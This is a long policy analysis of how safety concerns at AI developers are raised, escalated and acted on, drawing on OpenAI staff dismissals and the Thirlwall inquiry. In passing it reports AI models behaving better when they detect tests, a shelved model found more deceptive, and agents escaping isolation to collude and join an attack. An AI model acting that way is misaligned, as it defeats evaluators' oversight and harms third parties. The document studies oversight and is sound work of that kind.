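The letter's warning of a chilling effect is easier to believe than its claims about OpenAI's motives, because the warning could be true even if those claims are false. An engineer who has to answer an evaluator's email tomorrow knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not what they did wrong. Even if OpenAI was entirely right, she has good reason to say less. However, the three had already left when they described their colleagues' fear, and they offer no survey or count. An anonymous survey of the remaining safety staff would be much better evidence.

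### Congress and the law

The main official response by the end of October was a letter that Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and set out 11 groups of questions to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. These are the right questions, but individual members of Congress can't make a company answer them, which usually takes a subpoena from a committee.

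Two official investigations of OpenAI were already under way, on matters other than the dismissals. California's attorney general had issued a subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The law may not help the researchers much even if their account is correct. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that California protects employees who blow the whistle to the government, law enforcement or inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

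On Bullock's reading, OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak could be lawful even if its only reason was that it disliked how much he told METR, a safety investigator the company itself had invited in. He would have a better claim if he could show that he was dismissed for something he said to his own managers. A court ruling on whether the law protected him would therefore not settle whether OpenAI had treated him fairly.

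Some advocates for whistleblowers have already drawn conclusions from the timing of the dismissals. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-like access. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed two days later.

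The timing looks bad, but the argument depends on contact with evaluators being the offence, which OpenAI denies. A company can want outside evaluators and still object to an employee giving them more than it agreed to. The article is more convincing when it argues that the public shouldn't have to take OpenAI's word, since the company had been slow to disclose several incidents involving its agents.

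The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to cut METR's access. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators, and people will be able to check this because METR can say how much access it gets. During the summer OpenAI had given METR and Redwood six days, which critics considered too short. But METR's future access would not show whether the dismissals were fair or a pretext.

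### The exit agreements and Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had faced similar accusations two years earlier. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

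Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing this, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI such powers. Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released former employees from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

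OpenAI may well never have enforced the threat, but someone who expects to lose a million dollars by speaking will usually keep quiet, and nobody will hear about it. The agreements were also aimed at the people best able to say whether OpenAI's internal routes worked, since former employees no longer have a job to protect. If few of them criticised OpenAI before May 2024, the agreements they had signed may be the reason, so readers should be cautious about older evidence.

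That summer, a group of senators wrote to OpenAI, citing the press reports on exit agreements. They asked the company to describe its policies against retaliation, its channels for raising concerns and the people those channels report to. Senator Schatz's office released the letter. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October. The senators' questions and that year's other complaints about its agreements may have contributed to that decision.

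Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 is closer to the October dispute. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In an interview summarised in *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, he said he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets better against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He said he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. Human resources, he said, told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sending the memo to directors.

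OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that, in interviews before the dismissal, the company asked him about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

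Aschenbrenner's account of the warning, if accurate, is more damaging to OpenAI than anything known about the October dismissals, where the link to a safety concern is inferred. He says human resources told him directly that the warning was for taking a security concern to the board. The concern had reached people with the power to act on it, and a department they could have overruled disciplined the person who brought it to them. But this is his version, and the public has not seen the written warning, which would show whether he is right.

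In both disputes, safety researchers consulted outsiders, said they had taken out the sensitive parts, and lost their jobs over what was left. OpenAI denied each time that their views on safety were a factor. The similarity is a reason to look harder at how the company handles such cases, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in either. The disputes may have arisen only because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

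### What public departures can reveal

Some people resign rather than wait to be dismissed, and then explain why in public. As with concerns that reach journalists, it matters whether the person tried an internal channel first. Even if they did, the channel may have worked, because the board may have listened to the concern and disagreed.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He said that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. A hotline or a guardian would have added almost nothing, because Leike was a senior manager who could already speak to the leadership whenever he wanted. His problem was that the leaders disagreed with him and made the final decisions.

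Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own internal channels. NPR reports that the break-in at Hugging Face contributed to his resignation, which came with dire warnings about where the technology was heading and caught lawmakers' attention. But the agents in that incident belonged to OpenAI. Anthropic's reporting policy could not have fixed a problem at another company, because even a perfect internal channel reaches only one company's leaders. Someone who fears what the whole industry is doing has good reason to address the public or the government instead.

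Anthropic said in the same month that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. That could partly address a worry about the industry, since evaluators who work with several companies can compare them. The announcement doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic had considered Coxon's own concerns before he left.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI and his October 2026 essay about the company need the same care. Counting either man's departure as a failure of an internal channel would require knowing whom he told, when, and what answer he got. Companies could help by asking these questions in exit interviews, with someone from outside the person's management line present, and by giving the board the answers. Departing employees have less to lose by being frank, provided that nothing they sign when they leave penalises it.

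### Equity, jobs, visas and secrets

The withdrawal of the 2024 exit agreements protected employees' vested equity but not their unvested equity, which they normally lose when they leave, even without a special clause. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she keeps $1.5 million and loses $2.5 million. If she thinks reporting a concern at that point carries a 10% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $250,000, before counting lost salary. That loss rises with the company's value, so it is likely to be highest at the most successful developers.

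Safety researchers have a small job market. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research. Those three organisations represent most of the kinds of employer that want safety researchers. Evaluators rely on developers for access to models, so an evaluator might hesitate to hire someone a major developer has publicly accused of mishandling secrets.

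This pressure may be weaker than it seems, though. Skilled AI researchers are in great demand, and some employers may be more willing to hire someone who has had a dispute with OpenAI over safety.

Losing a job is a more urgent risk for staff on work **visas**. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled employees, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. An application for permanent residence may also depend on the employer. A researcher on an H-1B with $1.5 million in shares can afford a year out of work but may still have to leave the country. How often this keeps AI researchers quiet is unknown, but a developer could ask in a staff survey.

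**Confidentiality** may be the hardest of these pressures to relieve, because it covers the evidence. A nurse reveals no trade secrets by telling a regulator that an infusion pump accepts a tenfold overdose. A researcher who thinks that a new training method makes a model harder to monitor can hardly explain why without describing the method. She mishandles company data if she keeps a copy of the test results, but without one she will have nothing to show when she loses access to the company's systems, which can happen within minutes. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out after the meeting in which he learned of his dismissal.

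The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. So a researcher who suspects that her employer has broken a law can usually show her evidence to her own lawyer. The Act does not protect her if she shows it to METR, or if her concern is that something legal is dangerous.

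Secrecy also limits the evidence that both sides can make public. The October researchers could not publish their messages to prove that they had removed everything sensitive, since OpenAI might disagree about what counts as sensitive. Publishing the information that OpenAI says they mishandled would spread it further, and the company has some duty to protect former employees' privacy, so its silence is not evidence that it lacks proof.

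### A rule that fits both stories

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation but still allows ordinary "performance management". It also lists mishandling data as misconduct. Each rule is reasonable by itself, since reporting a concern should not make anyone immune from discipline.

Together, however, the rules let the company decide which kind of case it has. If OpenAI really did dismiss the three for leaking, the public would see a brief statement about sensitive information, a refusal to give details and a denial that safety concerns played any part. The public would see the same if OpenAI had wanted to be rid of three troublesome people and searched their messages until it found a breach. In both cases OpenAI could truthfully say it had followed its policy, because there was a breach and the policy allows discipline for it.

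Rules on data are especially likely to cause this problem for safety staff. Someone who deals with outside evaluators makes many small decisions every week about what to tell them, and a strict reading of six months of that person's messages would probably turn up a mistake. An engineer who never speaks to outsiders has no such decisions to get wrong. A company could therefore apply its data rules without bias and still find most of its offenders among its safety staff.

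The relevant comparison is therefore with colleagues who did the same things. Suppose 30 people at OpenAI dealt with outside safety organisations that summer. If 20 of them used disappearing messages and only three lost their jobs, the messages do not explain the dismissals, and OpenAI would need to give another reason. If only the three who were dismissed used them, OpenAI's account becomes much more convincing. Only OpenAI could count how many people used them.

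The policy gives dismissed employees no one outside the company to turn to. Compliance, employee relations or security normally investigates misconduct, and a complaint of retaliation would go to one of the same departments. A researcher who believed that security had looked for a pretext to dismiss them might have to rely on security's colleagues in Compliance to confirm it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

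Much of the October dispute is about ordinary facts. Unlike a prediction about how a model will behave, most of the disputed points probably left a record:

| Disputed point | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Did Wang ask to lose access to the executive's email? | Her requests to the IT department, with dates |
| Did she open the message by accident and report it at once? | The email system's log and her message to the executive |
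| Was Korbak allowed to tell METR what he told it? | OpenAI's instructions to him, and METR's copies of his messages |
| Did Balesni's managers approve what he shared? | His messages to them, and the versions before and after he removed details |
| Did OpenAI treat others in the same way? | A sample of messages from colleagues with similar duties |
| Did their views on safety influence the decision? | Messages between the people who decided, from before the investigation began |

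OpenAI holds most of these records, so a finding would need someone both sides trusted to read them. An outside lawyer could do most of the work, with a technical expert to judge whether a detail was really sensitive. Both could sign confidentiality agreements and read everything on OpenAI's premises. The researchers should have a say in choosing them, since they are unlikely to accept a finding from someone OpenAI picked alone.

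The OpenAI Foundation says the Safety and Security Committee's remit covers all of OpenAI, so the committee would be a natural body to commission the review. Zico Kolter chairs it, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has joined it. Christiano founded the organisation from which METR later split off, so he should probably stand aside from a case that depends on what somebody told METR. Several other members could handle the case.

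Some of the missing safeguards had to be in place before the dispute began. When OpenAI invited METR in, it could have given Korbak a single page listing what he could share, who could approve exceptions and which messaging system to use. The system should have kept a copy of every message, which would have protected Korbak from a false accusation and OpenAI from a leak. According to the letter, the company was writing its policies as it went along. That is understandable in an unprecedented investigation, but when policies are still being written, a first mistake should normally lead to a correction rather than a dismissal.

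OpenAI should also have put each allegation in writing, with the rule allegedly broken and the date, and let the person respond before it decided. The three researchers say rumours were circulating a week later, including allegations about a shared board-level memo that nobody had raised with them. If OpenAI feared further leaks in the meantime, it could have cut off their access to its systems and kept them on full pay, with their equity still vesting and any visa still in force. That would have removed the danger within an hour and left time for the kind of pre-dismissal review that the NHS trusts lacked.

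The reviewer could publish the findings without revealing any secrets. For each person, the findings could state whether the person broke a written rule, how serious the breach was, whether colleagues had done the same without punishment, and whether safety concerns influenced the decision. Both sides would have to agree to publication in advance, because otherwise the losing side would be tempted to keep the findings private.

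OpenAI could still do this. Balesni has publicly invited the company to put any specific concerns to the three in writing, although he doubts it will. A review might well reach different conclusions about each of them, because accidentally opening an email, talking to an invited investigator and sharing a document with other companies are very different acts. OpenAI announced the three dismissals together and gave one reason for all of them, so a clear breach by one person could make the other two look guilty. A weak case against one could also make the company look dishonest about all three.

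## How a report reaches a decision

A company can protect everyone who speaks up and still lose their concerns, because a report has to pass through several hands before anyone acts on it. There are usually six steps, and somebody can hold up the report at each one:

| Step | What should happen | Who can stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Someone sorts the report by type and urgency | The recipient, by treating it as a personal quarrel |
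| Expert review | A competent person with no part in the disputed work examines the evidence | The manager who controls the expert's time or access to data |
| Escalation | The evidence goes to a decision-maker | Anyone on the way who replaces it with a reassuring summary |
| Decision | The decision-maker accepts or rejects the concern | The decision-maker, by asking for yet another review |
| Reply | The reporter learns the decision and the reasons for it | Lawyers or human resources, by citing confidentiality |
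| Appeal | Someone else looks at the matter again | The first decision-maker, if an appeal needs their consent |

A report can stall without anyone refusing it. A manager can delay it by asking for one more analysis, which looks careful. If each of the six steps took two working days, which few people would call slow, the process would take 12, and a release might be only seven working days away.

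Mistakes in triage can be especially harmful because the first label determines who sees the report next. Human resources staff can't judge medical evidence or a model's test results, so a safety concern sent to them as a dispute between colleagues may never get expert review. Something similar happened at the Countess of Chester Hospital.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

Deaths on the hospital's neonatal unit rose in 2015 and 2016. Juries later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. Ham (2026) notes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the Criminal Cases Review Commission was still considering in September 2026 whether she should be able to appeal. Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry reported the same month. It examined what the hospital did with its doctors' suspicions, which matters whether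 or not Letby is guilty, and did not re-examine the convictions.

The suspicions reached the hospital's leaders. Clinicians raised the possibility of deliberate harm early on, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). Sue Hodkinson, then the hospital's director of people, recalled in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) that consultants told executives on 30 June 2016 that they were extremely concerned about one member of staff. The board held an extraordinary meeting in July and accepted the executives' plans. Managers moved Letby to clerical duties, but the hospital's leaders did not go to the police until May 2017, more than ten months after the consultants' warning.

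Even then, the executives may not have pressed the matter. According to Moritz (2024), the minutes of their 12 May meeting with police included the statement that there was "nothing that could potentially be evidence of a criminal investigation". Tony Chambers, then chief executive, denied to the inquiry that he had been discouraging an investigation.

The executives had some grounds for doubt. Private Eye, a magazine sceptical of the convictions, describes the outside opinions they obtained. Reviewers from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health heard that the consultants' suspicion rested on Letby's presence at each death and a "gut feeling". A doctor who reviewed 17 cases found significantly suboptimal care in 14. In April 2017 a barrister told the board he could see no evidence of a crime. The medical director, Ian Harvey, has denied ignoring warnings and said the executives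 were prepared to follow the evidence.

None of these reviewers had the police's powers to investigate whether someone was harming babies on purpose. The inquiry found that the Royal College should have known this was a matter for the police as soon as the hospital engaged it. Staff had been waiting for a certainty that only an investigation could provide. *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026) quotes Thirlwall's explanation that nobody seemed to understand that suspicion alone required action to protect patients.

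Meanwhile the matter became a staffing dispute. Letby raised a grievance, a formal employee complaint, about the executives' decisions about her. It occupied the hospital from September 2016 to January 2017, judging by the chapter list in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*. She won, and the consultants then came under pressure to attend mediation with her. Some later said managers had forced them to apologise.

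A grievance hearing can establish whether managers treated a nurse fairly, but not why a baby collapsed. Hodkinson acknowledged that she had known NHS staff to raise grievances to deflect criticism, though she thought Letby's raised separate issues. Even a fully justified grievance would not have answered the consultants' question. If Letby is innocent, a prompt and competent investigation would have served her better, too, than months of mediation and suspicion.

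### What the hospital's speak-up policy did

Under the hospital's 2013 Speak Out Safely policy, the concern could have reached the police. A designated officer would interview the person raising a concern and write a summary for both to agree on. If the concern involved ill-treatment of patients, managers might have to send the accused home on full pay immediately. The chief executive would decide whether there was a case to answer and consult the police if there appeared to be evidence of a crime.

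Witnesses disagreed about whether the executives had used the policy. Hodkinson said they had considered the concerns under it from the start and documented everything, but had formally recorded that they were using the policy only in 2017. Counsel to the inquiry replied that there had been no written interviews of the kind the policy described, and that the chief executive had not decided whether there was a case to answer. Dee Appleton-Cairns, who worked in human resources, had testified that Hodkinson and Harvey chose not to follow the policy.

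One obvious flaw in the speak-up policy was that its designated officers included Hodkinson, Harvey and the chief nurse, Alison Kelly, all executives already involved in the dispute. A consultant who distrusted the executives' response could have ended up raising the concern with the same people.

The new national guardian scheme did not fix this flaw. The hospital later made those three executives and its head of legal affairs its guardians, according to The Independent's *‘A sick joke’*. In board papers from November 2017, the trust explained that it had no "dedicated resource" for independent guardians. It did not appoint one until May 2019.

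The speak-up arrangements therefore played almost no part in getting the concern to the police, because the people who would have had to start the formal process could decide that their meetings were an adequate substitute. The policy was not badly drafted. An assessment submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry concluded that it "says all the right things to promote whistleblowing".

### A duty to examine and answer

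The consultants had access to decision-makers that many NHS staff lack, but it was not enough. A general duty on the executives to examine the evidence and reply might not have been enough either, because they could have cited their outside reviews as the examination and their meetings as the reply. A useful duty would have required them to write down the consultants' actual question, choose someone able to investigate it, and explain any decision to do nothing.

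The board could have insisted on this. One non-executive director, a former local authority chief executive, warned the nursing director that Letby might endanger patients even under supervision. The rest of the board appears to have agreed with the chair that the executives had done enough. Ham, who has sat on several NHS boards, criticises the inquiry for not holding the board responsible. He also points out that non-executives typically work three or four days a month and rely on executives for information. This reliance was a serious weakness at Chester, where the executives were in dispute with the doctors.

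The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for suspicions that a healthcare professional has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act immediately on any suspicion raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it and however unsure the person raising it was. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgement.

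An AI developer couldn't apply the whole protocol to alignment concerns. Hospital staff very rarely suspect murder, while researchers disagree about models all the time, and a company that restricted a model after every disagreement would never release one. A developer could still adopt the rules that a concern must be examined even if the person who receives it doesn't believe it, and that anyone who closes a case must write down why.

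### What boards learn from guardians' reports

The Chester board held a special meeting about the deaths, but boards usually hear from a guardian only through periodic reports, which many receive every quarter. These reports give the number of cases and their themes, such as bullying or patient safety. They may also cover which staff groups came forward, how many people reported anonymously and how many said they were treated badly for speaking up.

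Suppose a guardian receives 40 cases in a quarter. Seven concern patient safety, down from nine the quarter before. Six of the seven are about late discharge letters, and the other is about an infusion pump that accepts a tenfold overdose. A director who sees only the totals may reasonably conclude that things are improving. The guardian may have removed the details to protect the nurse who reported the pump, especially if the board meets in public.

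The board would also learn about the pump late. A concern that arises midway through a quarter is six or seven weeks old when the quarter ends. If the guardian then takes a month to write the report, the board learns of the problem after about ten weeks.

Periodic reports reveal patterns that no single case would show. Four minor complaints from the same ward may point to a bad manager or a shortage of staff. But urgent concerns also need a faster route, and Thirlwall recommends one for data on neonatal units. A trained person at each hospital would report to the board at least every six months, but go to the medical director and the board immediately if the data required action.

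Someone has to recognise which concerns are urgent, so the test should be simple. A guardian could tell a named director the same day about any concern that, if true, might lead to death or serious injury before the next board report. An AI developer could apply the same rule to any serious concern about a model it plans to release before its next board report.

### Nine days before a release

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on 400 scenarios in which it could break its operator's rules. The model breaks them in five (2%) of the 250 scenarios where its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and in 18 (12%) of the other 150. It is Monday, and the company plans to release the model on Wednesday of the following week.

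The difference is too large to put down to chance. The model may behave better because it detects the test, or the scenarios it recognised may have given it less reason to misbehave. A colleague could remove the clues from those scenarios and run them again, which might take three days. The company has time to learn much more before the release if someone starts soon.

**At OpenAI**, she would normally raise the result with her team first. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most disagreements, but it could discourage a junior evaluator whose seniors have debated the matter thoroughly and are wrong.

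If her team lead dismisses the result, she can go to Compliance the same day. Compliance reviews only the decision process, so her case is much stronger if the Safety Advisory Group hasn't seen her figures. If it hasn't, she should report the missing information rather than her disagreement with the release.

Compliance promises to help ensure "timely consideration", but the policy doesn't suspend the release during the review. If she could show that someone had deliberately hidden the result, she could report misconduct instead. Even then, her update could come three weeks after the release.

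An Anthropic employee with a worrying test result would first have to work out whether it showed a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It would not necessarily be one, but she could ask informally. Even if it was a breach, her report might not reach the board until the quarterly update, unless the company had already substantiated it and found a material safety risk. She could also comment on a draft Risk Report if one was open for comment at the time.

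**SB 53**, the California law, would help little with the timing even if her finding met its definition of a danger from a catastrophic risk. Her first monthly update could come three weeks after the release. If the quarterly report to officers and directors were scheduled independently of the release, it would have only about a one in ten chance of falling within the nine days. She could call the Attorney General on the first afternoon, but the company would not have to delay the release until the Attorney General responded.

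| Written step | Latest date, counting from her report | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acknowledges a misconduct report | Day 2 (a target) | 7 days before |
| **The company releases the model** | **Day 9** | |
| OpenAI updates someone who reported misconduct | Day 30 | 21 days after |
| SB 53 monthly update to the employee | About day 30 | About 21 days after |
| Anthropic's quarterly update to its board | About day 91 | About 82 days after |
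| SB 53 quarterly report to officers and directors | About day 91 | About 82 days after |
| OpenAI responds to a safety concern | No date | Unknown |
| Anthropic finishes investigating a report | No date | Unknown |

In practice her report could move much faster. The evaluator may know the head of research, who could order the rerun that afternoon, and both companies have good reason to want to know about such a result. If this informal route fails, she has to rely on the written steps, and a company could follow every one of them and still release the model before anyone with authority had looked at her evidence.

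### Two cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has shown that test results can stop a release. In September 2026, warning signs from testing reached people who could act on them, and they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the company had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

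That is a point in OpenAI's favour, but the evaluator in the nine-day example would face a harder task. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that the company already accepted as a standard. Her finding casts doubt on the tests themselves, and a model that behaves well because it recognises them would probably pass. She would need someone to act on evidence that made a good score less reassuring.

The Hugging Face incident in July is less encouraging. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Koch and two other critics of the company write that OpenAI had already caught the agents breaking out of isolation to collude, but failed to monitor their reasoning.

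If this is right, somebody saw a warning sign before the attack, but the warning may not have reached anyone with the authority to stop the evaluation. An engineer may have noticed the collusion, fixed the immediate fault and told nobody senior, or a senior person may have heard about it and decided to continue. A better escalation channel would help with the first failure, while the second would call for a better decision-maker or a rule that removed the choice. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing when staff first noticed the collusion, whom they told and who allowed the work to continue.

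Hundreds of agents can also do a lot of damage while a compliance officer is asleep, so nine days would be far too long for a case like this. A better safeguard would be to halt the evaluation automatically if agents break out of their confinement, and to require written approval for a restart from a named person who does not run the evaluation.

### Getting an answer before the release

A developer could tie its **response clock** to the release date instead of giving every report 30 days. In the nine-day example, this timetable would work:

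1. The evaluator reports the result on Monday.
2. By noon on Tuesday, the recipient marks it urgent and finds an expert who did not work on the model.
3. The expert removes the clues from the scenarios and runs them again from Wednesday to Friday.
4. A decision-maker rules on the concern the following Monday.
5. The evaluator has until Tuesday to appeal, and the company releases the model on Wednesday if she has not appealed or has lost.

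The timetable is so tight that one absent expert could cause a missed deadline, so the company also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the release goes ahead anyway, the people who want it have a reason to be slow, whereas making it wait for a ruling gives them a reason to find the expert quickly. A deadline also does nothing to improve the answer, because a reply can meet it without giving any reasons, as in "we looked at this and we disagree".

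A written decision with reasons would make empty answers harder to give. The decision-maker would have to state what the evaluator found, what the rerun showed, why the company was or was not going ahead, and what further evidence would change the decision. Writing this might take two hours. Whoever heard an appeal could then examine the reasons, and if the model later misbehaved, the board could check whether the decision-maker had been careless or just unlucky.

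People who write many such decisions may start to copy and paste them. To prevent this, the company could require each decision to address the reporter's main evidence specifically. For example, "The rule-breaking rate stayed at 2% when we removed the clues" would be acceptable, but "The launch review considered evaluation awareness" would not.

**Direct access to the board committee** would help if the evaluator doubted the decision-maker. At Chester, the directors heard mainly from executives, so they had little chance to compare the consultants' evidence with the executives' summary. An AI evaluator should be able to send the committee her own two-page account, with the test results attached and no editing by executives.

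But directors are part-time. If they work as much as NHS non-executives, each would spend about one day on the company's business during the nine days. Most could not judge the statistics without help. The committee would need one member on call before each major release, with an outside expert to advise. Even then, the member might agree that the evidence was worrying but have no power to act before the next meeting.

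A **power to pause** the release would solve that problem. The best holder would be an officer whom only the board can appoint or dismiss. The officer could delay a release for up to five working days if a serious concern had not been competently reviewed. The board committee would then have to let the release proceed, restrict it or postpone it further. To order a delay, the officer would only have to decide that nobody independent had properly checked whether the model was dangerous.

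The deadline and the written reasons take little enough effort to apply to every serious safety concern. Direct access to the committee should be available only on appeal, because directors who received every technical disagreement would soon stop reading them. The pause matters most when a release is hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo any harm already done, but it can't recall model weights it has published.

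### Delay and false alarms

A developer has good reasons to be wary of giving anyone the power to pause a release. Most warnings will turn out to be wrong or minor, and if each could stop a release, the company might never ship anything. Delay can also do harm, for example when the new model fixes a security weakness in the old one. Reviewers may also stop paying attention after repeated false alarms and miss a real problem.

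Some employees might also use the pause to slow AI development in general. Hundreds of OpenAI staff signed the July letter in favour of slowing the most advanced development, and someone who believes the whole industry should slow down has a reason to find a problem with every release. Managers would be right to worry about this, although it would be unfair to assume any particular signatory would do it.

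These arguments are strong against letting any employee veto a release, but much weaker against letting any employee start a review. Under the timetable above, the evaluator's concern gets an expert examination and a ruling without delaying the release. If the rerun shows no problem, the company has lost three days of one expert's time. An employee who opposed every release could keep starting reviews, but would have to persuade an independent officer to pause each release.

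A company can compare the cost of a pause with the harm it might prevent. If each day's delay costs $10 million, a five-day pause costs $50 million. For a catastrophe causing about $1 billion in damage, SB 53's minimum for catastrophes defined by damage, the pause is worth its cost if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing that harm. For a fault that would cause $20 million in damage, the same pause would cost more than it saved, even if the damage were otherwise certain.

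Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely for a new model. A delay would cost the company money, while the public might suffer most of the harm from a release, so executives who consider only the company's losses will pause too rarely. An officer with no shares in the company would have less reason to make that mistake, but might pause too often if they never have to answer for a missed release date. The five-day limit and the committee's ruling would keep the losses from unnecessary pauses fairly small.

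A problem that an evaluator finds the night before a release is harder to handle, because there is no time for an expert review and the officer would have to choose between pausing the release and accepting an unexamined risk. But an employee who had known about the problem for a month should have to explain the delay. Fear of a hostile manager would be a good explanation, and the company should then ask why its earlier routes had felt unsafe.

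The board should tell staff each year how many pauses there were and how many led to a change. If ten pauses in a row uncover no problem, the board might shorten them or ask for stronger evidence before starting one. It should be careful about abolishing them, since a run of ten could still happen by chance even if one pause in five would catch a real problem.
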